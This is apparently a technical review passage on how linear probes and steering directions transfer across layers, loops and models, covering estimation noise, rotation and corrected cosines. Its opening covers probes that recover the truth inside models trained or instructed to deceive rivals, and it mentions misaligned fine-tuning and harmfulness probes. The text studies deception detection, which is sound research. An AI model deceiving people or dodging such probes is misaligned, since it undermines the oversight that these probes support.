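In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to deceive rivals, the probe trained on allies had a final-layer AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer. On the same activations, a probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth. The prompt stated the bit outright, so the second probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt. When an instructed version of the model had to work out the bit from a comparison, the truth became readable only after layer 16, but a probe trained on both allies and rivals again reached an AUROC of 1.000.

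The same method could be applied to conversations by training a probe on some of the chakra questions, asked both before and after the conversation and always with the factual labels, and testing it on the rest. If the probe succeeded, the original answer would still be represented after the conversation, but along another direction. Lampinen and colleagues took a step towards this by including opposite-day examples in their training data, but these separated the truth only from an instructed reversal, not from a role that develops over several turns.

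Refitting a probe at each point in a conversation would not be a safe substitute for using a single fixed probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compares 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes refitted on the ally cases for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival cases. A single fixed probe ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000, so much of the apparent change came from the refitting. But fixed probes can also mislead. One trained on stated bits fell to 0.282 on bits the model had to infer, while a refitted probe reached 1.000.

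Role-play doesn't always reverse a truth probe's classifications. Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play people such as Darwin and used a probe to score false statements that the person would have believed. The model adopted the identity in every test, but these statements scored only slightly higher than other false statements on the same topics. Fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the scores of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1. The probe could register larger changes, since fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of some false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28.

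The token position might explain why these results differ from the conversation study's. Sturgeon and colleagues probed the end of a statement in the user's message, where the model is processing a claim, while Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's own "Yes" or "No". However, Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the statement in the assistant's turn. The studies also use different models, probes and ways of setting up the role, so an experiment would have to probe both positions in the same conversation to test whether position matters.

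Steering gives mixed evidence on whether a direction keeps its effect when the earlier conversation changes. Lampinen and colleagues steered the model at the token before the answer, using a direction that pushes it towards "Yes" when there is no earlier conversation. The direction pushed the model towards "No" on chakra questions after the chakra conversation, but its effect stayed about the same after the consciousness conversation. They fitted this direction at a different token from the factuality probe, so the result doesn't show what the probe's own direction does.

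### The first wrong token

A signal can also fade within a few words. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) studies hallucinations, passages in which a model states something its sources don't support. Annotators had marked these passages, typically six to eight tokens long, in responses from three Llama-2 models and Mistral 7B.

Snel and Oh used no activation probes. They scored each token by measures of the model's uncertainty, such as entropy:

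H = −Σ p·log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible next token, so the entropy H is high when many continuations seem plausible. Like a moved probe, entropy uses the same formula at every position. It distinguished the first token of a hallucinated passage from tokens outside such passages with an AUROC close to 0.8, but for later tokens in the passage the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5.

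This makes sense if the model is uncertain when it picks a wrong name but not while finishing it. Once it has written the first piece of an invented surname, the remaining pieces are easy to predict. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, so it is low for these pieces even though they are still part of a false claim.

Part of the difference may be unrelated to hallucination, because the first token of a correct name is also harder to predict than the rest. Snel and Oh checked that tokens outside hallucinations didn't show the same pattern, but they grouped those tokens by their place in the text, not by whether they began a name or a number. A stricter test would compare the first tokens of false names with the first tokens of true ones. The first-token result also varied widely between responses.

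Snel and Oh suggest that hidden states might show the effect even more strongly, but a probe on activations could also do better on later tokens, since attention can carry information forward from the first token. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) describes hidden-state detectors that treat the beginning of a hallucination and its continuation as separate classes, which lets them learn a different signal for each. Position matters just as much for a detector that gives only one verdict per response. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that truthfulness is easiest to read at the tokens that state the answer. It therefore reads the end of the first sentence, where models have often just given the answer, instead of the last token of the response.

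## What wide and narrow transfer bands show about representational drift

Experimenters usually take a wide transfer band as a sign that the code for a concept stays the same across layers or positions, and a narrow band as a sign that it changes. This interpretation comes from neuroscience, where it depends on the noise being stable. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans*, for example, treats a classifier's failure at a moment it wasn't trained on as evidence of a different format only under that assumption.

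In a transformer, the noise changes across layers because later layers add their own variation. A transfer band can also be narrow because the probe was badly estimated, or wide because the signal is so strong that the probe still detects it after a large rotation.

### Band width and signal strength

Under the simple cosine rule, a probe moved to a layer where the concept's direction has rotated by θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the native separation. Suppose the direction turns by 10 degrees at every layer, always in the same plane, and the native separation is constant across layers. A layer counts as part of the band if the moved probe's AUROC is within 0.05 of the native probe's.

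| Native separation | Native AUROC | Largest rotation inside the band | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 84° | 17 layers |
| 1 | 0.76 | 38° | 7 layers |
| 3 | 0.98 | 45° | 9 layers |
| 8 | 1.00 | 73° | 15 layers |

The direction turns at the same speed in every row. The band is wide for the strongest concept because the classes are separated well enough for the probe to stay accurate as the direction turns. It is also wide for the weakest concept because even the native probe is close to chance, so accuracy can barely fall when the probe is moved.

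An experimenter can avoid this problem by defining the band as the layers where the moved probe keeps at least a set share of the native separation. With a minimum of 80%, the band is seven layers wide in every row. The share becomes unreliable when the native separation is close to zero, so this definition works only where the native probe clearly beats chance.

### How estimation noise narrows a band

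The table applies to probes that point exactly along the true direction. A real probe's direction is estimated from a limited number of examples, and the error in that estimate is easiest to calculate when the probe uses the difference between the two class means.

Let each class have n examples in d dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, and let the true class means be δ apart. Averaging n examples leaves a variance of 1/n in each coordinate of a class mean, so the difference between two means has a variance of 2/n per coordinate. The estimated direction is therefore the true difference, of length δ, plus an error whose expected squared length is 2d/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the error is almost perpendicular to the true difference, so the squared lengths add:

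|estimate|² ≈ δ² + 2d/n

The estimate's component along the true direction is about δ, which gives

cos² ≈ δ² / (δ² + 2d/n)

With d = 4,096 and n = 500, the error term 2d/n is 16.4. If δ = 1, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.24, an angle of 76 degrees. If δ = 8, the cosine is 0.89. To reach 0.89 with δ = 1, the experimenter would need 64 times as many examples, or 32,000 per class.

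Now suppose that a concept has exactly the same direction at two layers, with δ = 1 at one and δ = 8 at the other. The formula, combined with the earlier one for AUROC, gives these scores:

| Trained at | Tested at the weak layer | Tested at the strong layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak layer (δ = 1) | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Strong layer (δ = 8) | 0.74 | 1.00 |

At the strong layer, the probe from the weak layer scores 0.09 below the probe trained there, although the direction is the same at both layers. The gap arises because the weak-layer probe is a less accurate estimate of that direction. The reverse transfer shows this, since the strong-layer probe scores far above the weak layer's own probe when tested at the weak layer.

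Comparing the probes' weights alone would be misleading here. If the errors at the two layers are independent, the cosine between the two fitted probes is about 0.24 × 0.89 = 0.21, which looks like a rotation of 78 degrees. In practice the errors are probably correlated, which raises the cosine, because experimenters use the same texts at both layers and the residual stream carries much of those texts' peculiarities forward.

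Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, measured how large δ is in practice. Varshney split the examples into two halves, estimated the direction in each, and compared the results. Each half has n/2 examples per class, so the expected cosine between the halves is

cos(half 1, half 2) ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nδ²/d

In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, δ ranged from 33 to 61 across six layers. The halves agreed with a cosine of 0.98 to 0.99, within 0.0008 of the formula's prediction at every layer. For a concept this distinct, estimation noise could not explain a cosine of 0.5 between layers. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and also differ in topic and style, so δ is likely to be much smaller for a subtle concept tested on matched sentences.

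Varshney studied quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. With 4-bit weights, the direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Directions estimated from two halves of the data within the 4-bit model had a cosine of 0.980 with each other, with a spread of 0.005, so Varshney concluded that the direction had rotated slightly. This split-half reference has to come from the altered model because alteration can make the estimate noisier.

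*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of reference for directions estimated from patient cases. The researchers compared the cosine between two different directions with the agreement between estimates from two halves of the patients, rather than with 1.

For a comparison between layers l and m, the experimenter should measure the agreement at both. If a and b are the directions from two separate halves of the data, the corrected cosine is

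cos θ ≈ cos(a(l), b(m)) / √[cos(a(l), b(l)) · cos(a(m), b(m))]

Suppose the cosine between layers is 0.3, and agreement between the halves is 0.2 at the early layer and 0.9 at the late one. The corrected cosine is 0.3/√0.18 = 0.71, which lowers the estimated rotation from 73 degrees to 45. The correction becomes unreliable when the halves barely agree, because it divides by a number close to zero.

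### Weak signals in a looped model

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) moved probes in both directions between a place where information was hard to read and one where it was easy. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times on every token. Each pass, or loop, starts from the output of the previous one. A probe can therefore read layer 8 four times, and the layer's weights are the same each time.

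Kirin's probes ranked candidate answers to questions about mathematics, coding, logic, reasoning and alignment. To compare answers A and B, a probe computed

s = w·(h(A) − h(B))

from activations averaged over token positions. The subtraction cancels any constant shift, so a threshold shift can't affect the ranking. The score was the share of 600 held-out groups in which the probe's first choice was among the best answers, with chance at 0.28. The last two columns combine the native scores with the changes that Kirin reports for moved probes.

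| Layer | Native, loop 1 | Native, loop 4 | Loop 1 probe on loop 4 | Loop 4 probe on loop 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Kirin concludes that the direction encoding answer quality is largely the same on all four loops, and that the first loop holds the information so weakly that a probe trained there estimates the direction poorly. Probes trained on the first loop scored 0.11 to 0.21 lower on the fourth than probes trained on the fourth, a gap that would usually be taken to mean the first loop encodes answer quality differently. But at layers 16 and 24, probes trained on the fourth loop did about as well on the first as probes trained on the first. Probes pointing in an unrelated direction would have scored at chance, 0.12 to 0.15 lower.

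The scores at layers 16 and 24 also support this. Probes trained on the first loop scored higher on the fourth loop than on the first, as the weak-layer probe did in the example above.

However, a weak signal alone does not explain why the fourth-loop probes only matched the native probes on the first loop. The fourth-loop probes estimate the direction better, so they should have been more accurate, as 0.74 beat 0.57 in the example. Perhaps the direction also rotates somewhat between the loops, and the loss from rotation roughly cancels the gain from better estimation.

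Layer 8 is an exception. Its first-loop probe gained no accuracy on the fourth loop, and probes from loops 3 and 4 lost 0.067 and 0.045 on the first, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. Kirin acknowledges that the first loop may store part of the information differently at this layer. The native probe scored only about 0.06 higher than a probe trained at the same place on shuffled labels, which scored 0.35, and the fourth-loop probe lost most of that margin. The size of the margin is uncertain because each of these controls was a single fit and Kirin has not found out why shuffled labels gave more than 0.28.

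The cosine similarities between the probes' weights at loops 1 and 4 were 0.27, 0.55 and 0.54 at the three layers, compared with 0.82 to 0.96 between loops 3 and 4. The lower values don't establish that the direction changed because, as Kirin points out, a poorly estimated probe has a low cosine with a good one even when both read the same direction.

Kirin lists other possible causes of the asymmetry, including changes in scale or covariance between loops, components that exist in only one loop, and the short training of 60 steps, which may suit some loops better than others. Kirin also added the moves back to the first loop after seeing the other results, and ran them on only one model. In three related models, first-loop probes from the earliest layer tested lost 0.18 to 0.25 on the fourth loop, but Kirin did not run the reverse test there, so these losses could come from weak signal or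 rotation.

A real change of code can produce a transfer pattern quite different from Kirin's. *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* includes a simulation with a deep network whose state develops over time. Classifiers fitted to early states worked only at neighbouring moments. Those fitted to later states worked over a wider window but failed on the early states, whereas Kirin's fourth-loop probes still worked on the first loop.

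### Rotation across 29 models

The average cosine of 0.285 mentioned earlier comes from *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the largest survey of rotation. Its second version (August 2026) covers 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and deception, in 29 base models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, the direction at a layer is the difference between the mean last-token activations for about 250 sentences that express the concept and 250 matched sentences that don't.

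*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) defines segments of layers from a curve of how well the two classes separate at each layer. Each segment surrounds one peak and runs from one low point of the curve to the next, or to the end of the model. A concept has an average of 2.21 segments per model. In the survey, the cosine between the directions at a segment's first and last layers is 0.285, averaged over each concept's segments and then over all 493 combinations of concept and model.

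To check whether estimation noise could explain a value as low as 0.285, Henry split the sentence pairs into halves in seven of the models. The halves agreed with an average cosine of 0.970. This was measured at the layer where the classes separate best, but segments begin where separation is low, so the right reference for the 0.285 is probably below 0.970. *Geometric Evolution Maps* acknowledges this mismatch but considers the gap too large for it to explain entirely.

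According to the noise formula, if the direction did not rotate at all and the errors at the two layers were independent, directions estimated from separate halves of the data at the starting layer would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04. Agreement may be that low in a concept's first segment, which starts at the bottom of the model, before the last token has received much information from the rest of the sentence. It is unlikely to be that low in most other segments, so much of the rotation is probably real, though its average size remains uncertain.

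The average also depends on how the method divides a model into segments. Longer segments allow more rotation and tend to have lower cosines (correlation −0.53). Counting every segment equally, instead of averaging within each combination first, raises the average from 0.285 to 0.342.

All these cosines are absolute values, so a direction that reversed completely between two layers would count as perfectly stable. This means the survey can't detect inversions such as the one reported for Greek word order. In a transfer test, a reversal like this would turn a good probe into one with an AUROC near 0. Henry justifies using absolute values by saying that the sign depends only on which class the experimenter labels positive, but the labels are the same at both layers, so a change of sign between them would be a real reversal.

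For a concept that probes decode easily, even a rotation as large as the average would be easy to miss in a transfer test, as the earlier example with a cosine of 0.3 showed. *Geometric Evolution Maps* contains no transfer matrix, so the effect of the measured rotations on transfer accuracy is unknown. In Gilg and colleagues' preference matrix, transfer within the late block lost almost no accuracy, even at cosines as low as 0.5.

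### The search for a settled layer

Henry also proposed a rule for choosing a layer, which takes the direction at the end of a segment, where it should have finished rotating, and uses it at the next layer, called the handoff layer. To test the rule, Henry removed the direction from the activations at that layer and measured how much class separation remained at the end of the model. Removal at handoff layers suppressed the concept more than removal at the peaks of the separation curve in 341 of 493 cases (69.2%).

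The handoff layer's advantage could come from its depth. It is never earlier than the peak, and removing the signal later leaves the model fewer layers to rebuild it. The second version therefore compares each handoff layer with a control layer at a similar depth, chosen without regard to rotation. The handoff layers did better in 263 of 493 cases (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456).

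An earlier version of this control produced a win rate of 94.5%, but it compared removal at an average of 2.57 handoff layers with removal at one control layer. Henry withdrew the claim that the handoff layer is better than others at the same depth. The evidence for rotation doesn't depend on that claim, but the experiment gives no reason to think that a probe works best where rotation ends.

The survey also does not establish that directions stay fixed after a segment ends. Of the 1,091 segments, 493 end at the model's last layer, so they have no later layer to compare with. For the other 598, the average cosine between the direction at the segment's end and the one at the next layer was 0.828, and about half exceeded 0.85. Henry did not compare either direction with the one at the output, so the survey can't show whether a wide, stable block follows.

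In Gemma-2-2B, one of the models in the survey, a concept can be easy to read even though its direction is hard to estimate. Directions estimated from separate halves of the data agreed at only 0.760, yet probes trained on one half classified the other with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.999. Henry attributes the low agreement to differences between paired sentences being spread over many more dimensions than in other models. Extrapolating from a fitted curve, Henry estimates that Gemma-2-2B needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction.

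Removing the estimated direction from Gemma-2-2B left the concept just as readable, with an AUROC of 0.95 before and after. In GPT-2, the same operation lowered the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.64. In a model like Gemma-2-2B, mean-difference directions from neighbouring layers could have low cosine similarity just because neither direction is well determined.

### Different directions with the same effect

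Even well-estimated directions for the same concept can differ within a single layer. In *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built directions for risk-taking in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They derived some from instructions to take or avoid risk in a card or balloon game, and others from the model's own choices in the game. Adding either kind to the residual stream changed how much risk the model took.

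The two kinds of direction overlapped little. When the researchers removed from each the part it shared with the other, about 92% of the effect on behaviour remained. These experiments steered models and did not move probes between layers, but they suggest one possible reason for a low cosine between probes from two layers. If a layer has several nearly perpendicular directions for the same behaviour, the two probes may have learned different ones even though the model's representation did not change.

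The directions built from instructions, however, relied heavily on cues such as words for larger quantities. After the researchers removed twelve directions for such shortcuts, the directions built from instructions kept only 32% of their effect, while those built from choices kept 74%. But those built from choices kept only 7% of their effect when moved to the other game. The two kinds may therefore push the model towards the same choice without both representing risk-taking in general.

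Steering directions derived from instructions and from choices are separate where the experimenter adds them, but they depend on some of the same later processing. Kocielnik and colleagues steered with one kind of direction while removing the other from the model's activations at every layer and token. The steering effect fell to 61% for directions from instructions and 40% for those from choices.

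Comparing directions two at a time can exaggerate their independence. Kocielnik and colleagues also steered the models' answers to personality and risk questionnaires with directions built from descriptions of risk-seeking people. When they removed the overlap with one other family of directions at a time, an average of 72% of the steering effect remained, but 7% remained when they removed the overlap with all the other families together. An experimenter who compares layers only in pairs could similarly miss a small set of dimensions that all the probes share.

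*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis, reports that steering vectors trained with differently worded prompts pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

The direction of a probe's weights can also change while the difference between the class means stays the same, because the best weights depend on the noise too. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares a range of directions, from one fully adjusted for the noise to the plain difference between class means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for reading the concept differed from the best one for steering, which was closer to the mean difference. If later layers add noise along part of the old direction, a probe trained there will give that part less weight, and its cosine with the old probe will fall even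 if the mean difference is unchanged. Reporting the cosine between the mean differences as well as between the probes would help to distinguish changes in the noise from changes in the mean difference.

### Rotation that affects many concepts

Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests still worked when moved between models, even though the harmfulness direction rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. To test whether rotations of this size were specific to harmfulness, Tsatsos also measured 38 control directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. These rotated by comparable amounts, and the prompt-length direction rotated more than the harmfulness direction in every model family.

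The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy either. AUROC barely changed in the distilled models, where rotation was largest. In two chat models with a rotation of only 17 degrees, it rose by 0.027 and 0.006.

The same control would be useful between layers. If directions for text length, topic and sentiment all turn by similar angles from layer 10 to layer 20, the drift is a general change in the activations. If the sentiment direction turns much further than the others, the model has probably changed its representation of sentiment in particular.

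The probes' cutoff was less stable than their ranking of prompts. On a second set of prompts, the original probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but weren't. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.042. Looking only at false alarms could therefore make the change in the model's representation of harmfulness seem much larger than it was.

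Part of the transfer may come from the prompts' wording. A classifier given only the text had an AUROC of 0.73 on the first set of prompts and 0.64 on the second, where the original probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84. Every model receives the same words, so a probe that relies on them could transfer without any shared concept of harm. The same problem arises between layers, as with truth probes that detect the answer word.

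An untrained network provides a baseline for interpreting the width of a transfer band. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, the correlations for probes moved between visual styles fell from 0.38 and 0.53 to 0.07 and 0.10 when the image model had random weights. If a band across layers were just as wide in an untrained transformer, that would suggest that the probe relies on input information carried forward by the residual connections.

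### Tests that separate the explanations

The table lists common patterns in a transfer matrix, the usual interpretation of each, the main alternative interpretations, and tests that can distinguish them.

| Pattern | Usual reading | Rival explanations | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square block | The code is stable | A strong signal survives rotation; a cue from the input persists | Share of separation kept; corrected cosine; texts without the cue; untrained network |
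| Thin diagonal | The code changes at every step | Probes are poorly estimated; each layer adds variance along the old weights | More training examples; agreement between halves; standardization at each layer |
| Early probe fails late, late probe works early | The early code is different | The early signal is weak, so its probe is noisy | More training examples at the early layer |
| Early probe works late, late probe fails early | The code is replaced | Later layers add a second direction; the information is absent early | Native probe at the early layer; removal of the early direction at the late layer, followed by retraining |
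| Inversion | The code reverses | The correct label has changed; the probe tracks a correlated property | Updated labels; examples in which the two properties disagree |
| Accuracy falls, AUROC holds | The code changes | The mean has shifted; activations have grown | New cutoff; standardization at each layer |

For a square block, these tests measure only what a probe can read. Testing whether the model uses the information at those layers requires patching or steering, as in the preference experiments.

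For an inversion, the choice of examples matters most, as in the earlier test that scores the same sentiment words with and without a negation.

In the last row, a constant AUROC suggests a misplaced cutoff. In Varshney's simulations, a new cutoff recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift of all scores, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened relative to the noise. Varshney recommends fitting a line that predicts the new scores from the old ones on the same inputs. A pure shift changes the line's intercept and leaves its slope at 1, whereas a weaker signal changes the slope.

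Adding training examples helps distinguish estimation noise from rotation because it shrinks only the noise. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, where the direction is identical at both layers, the weak-layer probe keeps 27% of the strong layer's native separation with 500 examples per class, 62% with 5,000, and 93% with 50,000. If the direction had also turned by 60 degrees between the layers, each share would be half as large, and more training data could not raise it above 50%.
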